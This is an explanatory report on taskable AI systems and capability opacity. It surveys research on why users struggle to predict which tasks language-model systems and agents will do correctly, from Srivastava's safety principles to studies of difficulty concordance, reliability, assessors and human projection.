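# Taskable AI systems and users who cannot predict what they can do

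## What is a taskable AI system?

A taskable AI system is one that carries out tasks its user assigns and chooses its own steps for each. Examples include a household robot that can set the table or do the laundry, and a digital assistant that plans a holiday around its user's preferences. Because the user chooses the task, the system's behaviour differs from task to task, and its maker cannot list in advance everything people will ask it to do. Before assigning a task, the user therefore has to judge whether the system will do it correctly and safely.

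This report takes its definition of a taskable AI system from *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, a short position paper by Srivastava (2021), a computer scientist at Arizona State University. The definition covers systems that carry out high-level tasks by reasoning and planning over several time steps, whatever method they use internally. A task is "high-level" when the user names a result, such as a laid table, without specifying the arm movements that produce it. Srivastava takes "using" a system to mean only instructing it to change its behaviour, and he calls the people who may do so its operators. If a self-driving car takes instructions from every passenger, every passenger is an operator, including any children.

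### From the vacuum cleaner to the chatbot

A system is more taskable when the user's requests, rather than the designer's earlier choices, determine more of its behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner is not very taskable, since it has only one job, and its owner needs almost no skill to use it. It can still cause problems (Srivastava mentions one pulling on a loose electrical cable), but an owner who has watched it for a few weeks has probably seen most of what it will ever do.

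A robot that accepts goals is more taskable. Srivastava and Fainekos, in *Safety Beyond Verification*, describe a hospital robot that delivers medicines. Its designers can set a top speed and a maximum acceleration and check that the robot keeps to them on every errand. Those limits are necessary, but the designers can't tell from them whether the robot could take a critical drug to the wrong room, or whether staff can count on it in an emergency. That depends on the errand and the ward, which the designers didn't know. This is true even if the robot learns nothing and its software never changes after it reaches the hospital, because it computes new behaviour for each new goal.

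The general chatbot and the computer-using agent are at the top. The chatbot accepts any request a person can type, and the agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard on its user's behalf. A chatbot that answers one question and stops fits Srivastava's definition only loosely, because it takes only one visible step. Its user still cannot predict what it can do, because the same text box accepts requests for sonnets and for drug dosages and doesn't show which the system handles well. The word "agent" is more useful if it covers only systems that act through tools, software or a body over several steps.

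A system can rank low on this scale and still be dangerous. An industrial robot arm can badly injure someone, yet it belongs near the vacuum cleaner because skilled engineers set its task, day-to-day operators watch it from designated safe areas, and other people stay out of its reach. Factories keep people safe by limiting both what the arm does and who may change its task. A household assistant limited in the same way would be of little use. Srivastava therefore asks more of taskable systems meant for large numbers of non-experts. They should be easy to use safely, as a vacuum cleaner should be, and they should also make it easy for people to *learn* how to use them safely.

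### Actions and capabilities

A user can know every basic move a system can make and still not know what the system can do. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) shows this with a small game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. A computer program controls the hero, Link, on a grid that also holds walls, a key, a door and a monster called Ganon. To win, Link must defeat Ganon and collect the key, in either order, and then leave through the door. If he walks into Ganon's cell, he loses. The program can use five keystrokes: W, A, S, D and E. Pressing E picks up the key or defeats Ganon, depending on where Link is standing and which way he faces.

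A user can learn those five keystrokes in a minute and still have no idea whether the program can defeat Ganon. Keystrokes are too fine-grained to show this, and what the program achieves with them depends on the planning and learning algorithms that choose among them.

Verma and colleagues describe a system by a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* that gives the state following each action. The rules of the game fix all three, but not the policy, Π: *S* → *A*, which is the program's rule for choosing a keystroke in each state. Two programs can share *S*, *A* and *T* but differ in Π, so that one beats Ganon every time and the other runs into him by mistake. A software update that alters Π can add or remove an ability without changing the keyboard.

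Verma and colleagues describe a capability by its precondition and its effect, in words the user already knows. For "defeat Ganon", the precondition is that the monster Ganon is alive and the player is in the next cell, and the effect is that Ganon is no longer alive and its cell is empty. They wrote an algorithm that discovers such descriptions by testing the program in a simulator, then checked whether the descriptions help people. They gave 41 people a description of the keystrokes and 43 others a description of six capabilities. Everyone then saw five pairs of pictures, each showing a starting position and a final one, and chose the sequence that leads from one to the other. The people with capability descriptions were faster on all five questions and got more of them right. Some of that gain probably came from having less to count, since the two groups chose from different answer options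 and a route takes fewer capabilities than keystrokes, though sparing people that counting is part of the purpose of a capability description.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, notes that "capability" has no widely accepted definition. Researchers only observe behaviour in some context, such as after a particular prompt, and infer the capability from many such observations. A claim about a capability is therefore of little use unless it includes the conditions. A workable definition of a capability is a result the system can bring about by combining actions, under conditions that someone can state.

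"Functionality" is used even less consistently. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a set of 2025 tutorial slides by Srivastava and Verma, defines it as the set of low-level actions, but later gives a robot that has become able to travel from a laboratory to a warehouse as a case of "increased functionality", which sounds much more like a new capability. Srivastava's 2021 paper and Verma's *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* use the word for whatever a system does. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), uses it for whether a deployed product works at all. It is simpler to call a basic move an "action" and a result a "capability", and to avoid "functionality".

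### How one language model becomes many products

Most systems at the top of the scale run on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the model produces a continuation that may do the job. The user can ask for a poem and then a letter to the tax office by changing the prompt, without reprogramming the model or changing its learned parameters.

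Much of that text does not come from the user. The company behind a chatbot adds stored instructions before every conversation to set, for instance, the chatbot's tone or the subjects it should refuse. Users can often store their own instructions, such as "always answer in French", and some products insert notes from earlier conversations. The model receives all this as one long text, and a change to any part can change the answer.

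Tools let the model's text have effects. The software around the model includes in the prompt a list of available tools, such as a web search, a calendar and a program that runs code. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. If the user has connected an account, the tool works with the user's access and may be able to read mail, move files or spend money. A computer-using agent runs in the same kind of loop, but it receives pictures of the screen and produces clicks and keystrokes. Its user is in much the same position as someone watching Link. They know what the keys on a keyboard do but can't tell from that whether the agent will manage an expense claim.

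Suppose several people use the same assistant, running the same model, and ask it in the same words to move a dentist's appointment to next week. Someone who has connected nothing gets a draft message to send. If someone has connected a calendar, the assistant moves the entry to a free afternoon but doesn't tell the dentist. If they have also connected a mail account, the assistant emails the dentist, unless they have stored an instruction to ask before sending anything, in which case it asks first. Four optional connections, each on or off, make sixteen different systems under one brand name, and stored instructions add more.

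The interim report counts the tools and resources a system can use among the things that shape its capabilities. According to *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), users need to know, among other things, what information an agent can access and whether someone can interrupt it without side effects. The answers may change over time, and two colleagues who swap advice about what they think is the same assistant may well be talking about different systems.

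### What users know, believe and do

A lay user is someone who gives a system tasks without expertise in AI or in that system's design, such as a surgeon using a hospital robot. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava point out in *Asking the Right Questions* that most autonomous systems are not made by their users, and that the software may be unavailable, hard to understand or subject to change as it learns.

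The lay user instead has a mental model, a term researchers use in more than one way. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) repeats an established definition from human-computer interaction, in which a mental model is the user's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) limits the term to the user's understanding of the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task mainly needs to know about strengths and errors, so "mental model" is most useful as a name for the user's beliefs about what the system can do and how it behaves, which may be incomplete or wrong.

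Capability opacity means that a user cannot predict which tasks a system will do correctly and safely. It depends on the user as well as the system, since an experienced colleague may be able to predict what a newcomer cannot. It also differs from unreliability, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. For two others, the pattern is too complicated for a simple rule, if there is a pattern at all. Passengers of the car that handles bends badly can check the route on a map and take the train if the road winds, but passengers of the two without a simple pattern cannot predict which trips will go badly.

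A poor mental model can lead to overtrust, which is a mistaken belief, and to overreliance, which is a mistaken behaviour. Overtrust is the belief that a system is more able or reliable than it is. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automated equipment, describes it as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, although it classes trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. Overreliance is using or accepting a system's work beyond what its performance warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts both accepting a wrong output and delegating a task that the user should have kept. Overtrust and overreliance can each occur without the other. For example, a clerk who doubts a summary but forwards it to meet a deadline is overrelying on the system without overtrusting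 it.

Experimenters often apply a narrower test. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), overreliance means accepting an incorrect prediction and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Such cases are easy to count, but the test gives odd results outside the laboratory. A person who accepts every answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 would overrely once in every hundred answers, even if checking them all would be far more trouble than the one error. The test also barely applies to an agent that acts before its user has seen anything to accept or reject.

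Under-use is the opposite failure, in which people do not give a system tasks it would do well. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this "disuse" and overreliance "misuse", as Parasuraman and Riley did in 1997. The older sense of "misuse" is awkward now because people who write about AI safety generally use the word for deliberate harm.

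### Knowing how it works and knowing what it will do

Capability opacity differs from the more familiar complaint that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems. A person can know how a system works and still be unable to predict its behaviour. The designers of the hospital robot have its code, but as Srivastava and Fainekos explain, that code controls a computation that generates the robot's movements only later, for a particular user's task. Conversely, people often predict quite well what their cars will do without being able to describe a gearbox. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. Anticipating the failure is different from explaining it afterwards, and need not involve any model of the robot's mechanism.

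*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) offers some evidence that how predictable a system seems to people can differ from how well they predict it. The experiment used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program makes systematic mistakes, such as labeling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each of 200 people studied 20 of its decisions and then predicted its output on new sentences. Some also saw how much weight each word had carried, as a heatmap or a bar chart. People who saw heatmaps rated the program more predictable than people who saw bar charts did, but accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw heatmaps, bar charts or no explanation. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people predicted less accurately but felt just as able to predict the output.

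The result is limited because a program that sorts reviews is very different from a taskable system. The charts also gave participants only a partial view of how the program worked, since they showed how strongly each word counted but not in which direction. A fuller view might have helped them more.

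## Why is it hard to know in advance what such a system can do?

Users of taskable AI systems decide what the systems are for, so they can rely less on others to test and repair them than drivers can with brakes. Few drivers could explain how their brakes work, and hardly any test them before buying a car, but the maker has tested them and a garage can repair them. Systems that run on language models are even harder to predict because they also make mistakes on tasks that people find easy.

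### What designers can and cannot verify

An ordinary product is safe largely because it does few things. Its designers can write down how it should behave and then check, with tests or mathematical proof, that it does. Engineers call this verification. For example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. Its designers know this job before they build the system, and they can specify the distance it must keep from the car in front and state their assumptions about the road.

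If something goes wrong later, the owner can get help cheaply. Srivastava and Fainekos give the example of a driver who feels odd vibrations when braking and stops at a local garage. The mechanic can find the fault because the car has a limited number of parts and is much like every other car of its model.

With open-ended tasks, designers no longer know what results users will want, so they cannot specify those results in advance. They know even less about which movements or messages will produce them. The hospital robot's designers can verify its top speed but not that a medicine will reach the right room. A rule that every package must go to the room printed on its label would help with some deliveries, but it wouldn't cover a nurse's request to take a patient's evening tablets to wherever he happens to be. The designers would need a new rule for each kind of request the staff thought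 of.

Even a robot with no faults can surprise its user. Srivastava and Fainekos point out that people usually state what they want inaccurately, and that almost all practical planning methods produce suboptimal behaviour. Users may also not know the robot's physical constraints, such as how far its joints can turn.

Servicing also becomes harder if every robot adapts to its own home, because a technician who establishes that one robot is safe for one family's task learns little about the robot next door. Srivastava and Fainekos consider the engineering effort infeasible. Their argument is stronger for robots than for chatbots, because millions of people may use the same language model, and a fault that one of them reports probably affects others. The argument applies more to chatbots as they collect stored instructions and connected accounts, which make them less alike.

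Verification still works for limits that should hold whatever the task, and software can monitor some of these limits while the system runs. A shopping agent could be blocked from spending more than £50 without its user's approval, however it chose what to buy. That caps the loss, but the user still can't tell whether the agent will buy the right thing. Designers normally want to know whether a system meets their specification, while the user needs to know whether it will be safe for the task and surroundings they have in mind.

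### More tasks, more users, weaker guarantees

Srivastava's 2021 paper calls for systems that are easy for their operators to use safely (P1) and easy for them to *learn* to use safely (P2). He lists four dimensions for evaluating a system under P1 (E1 to E4), and P2 adds a fifth (E5). The table applies these dimensions to a robot vacuum cleaner, an industrial robot arm and a household robot that accepts any request.

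| Dimension | Vacuum cleaner | Industrial arm | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: who can operate it | Almost anyone | Engineers and trained staff | Everyone in the home |
| E2: how easily operators can change its behaviour | Easily, within one job | Only skilled engineers can | Easily, by asking |
| E3: which tasks it can do | One | A few, fixed in advance | Whatever people ask for |
| E4: what safety guarantee it offers | Little damage expected | Strong, if people follow strict rules | Physical limits only |
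| E5: how easy it is to learn | Almost nothing to learn | Specialised training | Depends on the request |

Drones are like the industrial arm because their safety depends on specially trained pilots. Srivastava observes that safety guarantees often weaken as the set of operators grows. Lifts are an exception. They once had attendants and now carry anyone who can press a button, but a lift does only one thing. The household robot is difficult because its buyers want it to do many tasks and to work for many operators.

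A maker can technically satisfy P1 by defining "operator" narrowly. Suppose a company sells a kitchen robot and says in the manual that operators must complete a forty-hour course. A buyer who skips the course asks the robot to fry something, and it starts a fire. The company can reply that operators can easily use the robot safely, and that the buyer was not an operator. P1 allows this excuse because it does not take into account how much training operators need.

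P2 closes it by redefining the operators as the people qualified to *start* learning, and E5 counts the prerequisites and the cost of training against the system. Srivastava thought some machines don't need to meet P2, such as a vacuum cleaner or a machine that doesn't adapt and has only a few operators. But he judged in 2021 that most AI systems then in use would do badly on E5.

Anyone who can type can use a chatbot within a minute, but to use it safely they have to learn where it goes wrong. They can do that only if its mistakes follow a pattern that a person can pick up. A chatbot may therefore do less well on E5 than it first seems to.

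### The models of 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this question, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, on 32 models that are now old: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The five kinds of task were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions and doing small office jobs such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers worded every question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

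They also needed to measure how hard people find each question, so they surveyed people and then looked for a simple feature that tracked the replies, such as the number of letters in an anagram. From that feature they calculated a score between 0 and 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35.

"Difficulty concordance" is their term for how closely a model's errors follow this human scale. A model with perfect concordance would answer everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its user would only have to learn that level. The real models became less accurate as questions got harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide, but they also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo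 mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear safe area was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

The researchers counted a reply as "avoidant" if it refused to answer the question or gave irrelevant text. The early models often gave such replies. The later models, trained to follow instructions, nearly always gave an answer, and a larger share of their replies were wrong. Avoidance rarely rose with difficulty, though it would in a person who knew their limits. Much of what the early models produced was irrelevant, so their avoidance wasn't a sign of caution. Still, users can see at once that an irrelevant reply is useless, but they may not notice that a plausible answer is wrong.

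Wording mattered as well. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but gets the sum right when the user types "3913 + 92 =". They measured the effect with a score for stability:

*s* = ½ [ P(correct with wording B | correct with wording A) + P(not correct with B | not correct with A) ]

A score of 1 means the wording never makes a difference. A score of 0.5 means that knowing how the model did with one wording doesn't help predict how it will do with another. The later models were more stable, but some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive to wording.

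In a separate survey, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They accepted few wrong answers on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, but they accepted more on the other questions.

The paper's title can mislead, because the newer models gave more correct answers than the older ones. But users were no better able to predict which answers would be correct. The study left out models that use tools or work through a problem in steps before answering, as most leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but call these examples anecdotal.

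### Are newer models more predictable?

Within a single kind of task, the errors of newer models seem to follow human difficulty more closely. The best evidence comes from *The Shared Word*, for which van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 puzzles, each with three clues to one Dutch word, and had three people attempt each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three people had solved and 72.5% of those that nobody had. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 78.9% and 31.4%. The 43 puzzles that nobody solved account for about half of Sol's errors and a little over a third of GPT-4.1's, though Sol still got about one in twenty of the easiest puzzles wrong.

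Results were similar on *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of planning problems in Bangla. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced correct plans for 96% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones. The style of the language made less difference, with Luna scoring 87% when the request was in formal Bangla and 82.5% when it mixed languages. But the benchmark's designers decided which problems were hard, so the result doesn't show that users would agree.

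How hard different kinds of task are for people can be a very poor guide to which ones an AI system can do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual questions of 17 types, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although Fable 5 is strong at reasoning and coding. None of the six models tested counted the tangled loops correctly in any of five pictures, and all three people got all five right. The models also tended to succeed on different questions, so a person who had learned what one model could see would know little about another. Gaps between human and AI performance can therefore be very large, but researchers often build tests like this one around known weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such gaps occur in ordinary use.

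Similar but smaller gaps appear within familiar tasks. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92% of the time. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, adding a red herring hurt the models' performance most on problems they had rated easy.

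Newer models also still answer when a person might not. Van Noord and Voors examined the puzzles that Sol and their best human solver got wrong. The person missed 79 and left 47 of them blank, so someone who relied on that solver would have had a warning in more than half the cases. Sol missed 28 at first marking and left only seven blank, each time because it ran out of room to work on the puzzle. Of its other wrong answers, 16 fitted one or two of the three clues. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt told the model to reply with a word.

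A simpler problem with agents is knowing whether one that completes a task once will complete it again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Each agent attempted every task five times, with settings that should keep random variation low where the model allowed them.

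If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. A combined reliability score, which also covers rewording, technical faults and the agents' stated confidence, rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a lot. The combined score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones.

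The agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Part of the apparent unpredictability comes from faulty tests, since an agent that does a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Nearly half of the 50 original customer-service tasks contained errors, and when the researchers removed those tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results better.

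The 2024 findings now hold only in part. Within some tasks, difficulty is a better guide to whether a system will succeed, and for many models the wording of a prompt matters less than it did. These changes help much less when a user moves from one kind of task to another or needs the same result every time.

### Forecasting success on a single task

A person may be unable to see a pattern in a system's errors that a statistical method can detect. Programs that researchers call assessors estimate the chance that a model will succeed on a task, and can do so before the model receives the task. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that scores models and assessors in pairs, so a slightly weaker model can score well if its successes are easier to predict.

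Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built an assessor that people can understand. It uses 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or attention to a long text. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with written descriptions of the levels. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and gave each model an ability score on every scale. A score of 4 means that the model has an even chance of success on questions at level 4.

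Comparing a model's ability scores with a question's demand scores gives a rough forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. One of the smaller DeepSeek models scores 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels 2, 1 and 0, so the model should succeed, and it gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. The harder part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3% of it right. A person who knew only that both tests measure "mathematical reasoning" could not have predicted this difference.

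To make precise forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical model, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and each language model's past results. They measured how well it separated successes from failures using the AUROC, which is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the language model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using a language model's average benchmark score as the forecast also gives 0.5, because it assigns the same chance to every question.

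The assessor scored about 0.84 on kinds of task it had already seen, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, its predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by about four percentage points on average. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, at 0.88, and the small models were less predictable, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to predict.

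This improves on average scores, but it doesn't yet give a user much assurance about a single important task. At 0.75, the assessor ranks a failure above a success in a quarter of such pairs. A forecast that a model has an 80% chance of success is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether to trust one with tonight's medication round. The study covered language models answering separate questions, not robots or systems that work with images. Few of its questions were at the highest level of difficulty, where the newest models are often used.

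### Human experts are unpredictable too

A hospital cannot verify a new doctor against a specification either. Doctors make mistakes on easy cases, have bad days and sometimes give different answers to the same question. People still manage to work with them, so it is fair to ask why an unpredictable machine should be worse.

Part of the reason is that human skills tend to go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same across many kinds of mental test. This is why an examination can work. A pharmacist who correctly answers a sample of questions about drug interactions can probably answer most of the others, and can also read a label and count tablets without being tested on either.

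A language model's skill at one task is a less reliable guide to its skill at another. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared tasks in which a model estimates the probability of some fact from a record. Performance varied greatly even between tasks that used the same dataset, so a model might predict one thing about a group of people well and another badly. Expertise in the subject did not explain the variation. The study concludes that anyone who wants to use a model for such a task should test it on that task.

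An exam result may also mean something different for a model than for a person. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that scores on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation on which GPT-4o scored 88%, depended mostly on whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. A person who passed the test would presumably be able to do the calculations in other settings too, but a model may not. Models' abilities must carry over to some extent, though, or the assessor could not have forecast their results on new tasks as well as it did.

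Professionals also answer for their mistakes. A doctor can lose their licence or face a claim for damages, so they have a reason to refer cases they would handle badly, which protects patients before anything goes wrong. A model has no licence to lose, but the company that deploys it can be liable. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. A company's liability protects users in advance only if it leads the company to build systems that decline work they would do badly. Between 2020 and 2023, the models that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested became less likely to decline such work.

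## How do people guess what an AI system can do, and where do they go wrong?

People mostly guess what an AI system can do from the little they have seen it do. Someone whose chatbot has just drafted a good letter may wonder whether to ask it about their tax return, which nobody has tested it on. They rely on what they know about other people, but one skill predicts another less reliably in a language model than in a person.

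### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. A person sees a model get one question right or wrong, and revises their belief about whether it will get another question right. This matters because users choose which questions to ask, and they choose by what they believe the model can do. Vafa and colleagues define a model's human-deployed performance as:

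Σₓ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a question and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The term *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of people's questions to this model that are question *x*. The sum is therefore the proportion of right answers among the questions people ask the model.

An ordinary benchmark uses the same sum, but the shares are the same for every model. If one model gets everything right that another does, and more, it can't score lower on any benchmark. Its human-deployed performance can still be lower, because people may ask it different questions.

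Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can answer every arithmetic question. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The user of model 1 notices its limits and uses it only for arithmetic. The user of model 2 decides that it is good at mathematics and trusts it with all three subjects.

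Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Model 1 answers 100 questions and gets them all right, so its human-deployed performance is 1. Model 2 answers 300 and gets 200 right, so its performance is only 0.67. That comparison is a little unfair to model 2, because its user gets twice as many right answers. A fairer score adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts a penalty *c* for each error. Model 1 then scores 100 and model 2 scores 200 − 100*c*. If *c* is 0.1, model 2 wins by 190 to 100. The two models tie when *c* is 1, and above that model 2 scores lower despite being more capable. At *c* = 3 it scores −100. A user who knew about the gap in model 2's abilities would avoid those questions and score 200 for any value of *c*.

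Vafa and colleagues ran a survey to learn how people generalise. Each respondent estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change the estimate. The survey did not name any model. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks that cover subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

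In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most pairs changed nobody's mind, which is reasonable because an answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, so the full set contains more of these than a random sample would. BERT estimated that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). It could predict from the wording of two questions whether a person would change their mind with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a forecast that used only whether the first answer was right. People's guesses therefore follow a pattern, which a model's abilities may or may not match.

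Vafa and colleagues compared this pattern of expectations with the answers of eight models. How closely the two should match depends on how much harm errors do. If a right answer gains the user 1 and a wrong answer loses them *c*, they should rely on a model only if they think its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 99% when *c* is 99. Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence, so people use them for high-stakes questions that the models get wrong.

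The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the top score of 0.392. The comparison also relies on BERT's estimates of what people would believe rather than on people's own judgements. The arithmetic shows that a more capable model can serve its users worse, but this comparison is weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer called Claire ended up in after several swaps, but got almost the same problem wrong when asked about her teammate Alice. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats such unevenness as an economic problem, in which a model that is very good on average may be of little use to people who can't tell where it is reliable.

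### Why failing an easy question looks so bad

Vafa and colleagues measured how beliefs change but did not propose a full theory of why. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer one in *Human Learning about AI*, starting with how people judge each other. In their "ability model", a person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a level of difficulty. People are more likely to succeed when they have more ability or the task is easier. Succeeding at a hard task is also stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one.

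Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 80% and 10%. A right answer to an easy question raises the chance that the pupil is strong to only 54%, but a right answer to a hard one raises it to 86%. A wrong answer lowers it to 31% if the question was hard and 20% if it was easy. The teacher is reasoning correctly, and examiners use similar models to mark standardised tests.

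People go wrong when they apply this reasoning to an AI system but judge a task's difficulty partly by how hard it is for people, an error Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. In their model, the difficulty a person thinks a task has for the AI is λ times its difficulty for people, plus (1 − λ) times its true difficulty for the AI. If λ is 0, the person judges the difficulty correctly, and if λ is 1, they assume the task is as hard for the AI as it is for people.

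They tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, and its success on a question was almost unrelated to how many people could solve it. 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten questions, and 911 others made the same estimates for ChatGPT. All participants tried the questions first, so they had some idea of how hard each one was.

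For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a question, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of a correct answer by nearly 7 points for a person and about 3 points for ChatGPT. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest questions, giving it roughly a 90% chance, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it 65%. It solved around 80% of both.

Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one more question and revised their estimate for a different, hard question. As the ability model predicts, a success raised their estimate more if the question they saw was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if that question was easy. The question's difficulty made less difference after failures than after successes.

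ChatGPT 3.5 and the models that Vafa and colleagues tested are now very old. Within some kinds of task, newer models' errors follow human difficulty more closely, so people who project human difficulty onto models probably make smaller errors there. But the experiments also measured people's habit of projecting, which may not change when the models do. This habit still misleads people about tasks such as counting the loops in a tangle, which people find easy and leading models of 2026 could not do.

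### Human-like presentation

Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to know whether people would drop the habit after seeing enough results. They prepared two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and the AI solved 66%. On the hard set people managed 23% and the AI again 66%. Participants took 60 problems one at a time, gave each to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end they decided who should do ten new problems of each type. The expected results of the four possible decisions are:

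| Easy problems | Hard problems | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |
| AI | People | 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9 |
| AI | AI | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |
| People | AI | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |

In theory, someone who fully assumes that AI finds the same problems hard as people do will never settle on the best option, which is to use it only for the problems where it beats people. When they see it beat people on hard problems, they conclude that it is more able than people and expect it to win on easy problems too. If they instead conclude that it is less able, they stop using it and see no more results that could change their mind.

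The researchers varied how they presented the AI. Some participants saw "Morgan", which had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box", with instructions that avoided comparing it to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A larger share of the black-box group also chose the best policy, 73% against 55%. The black-box description lowered people's expectations of the AI, but the difference in how many gave it every problem remained after the researchers controlled for those expectations.

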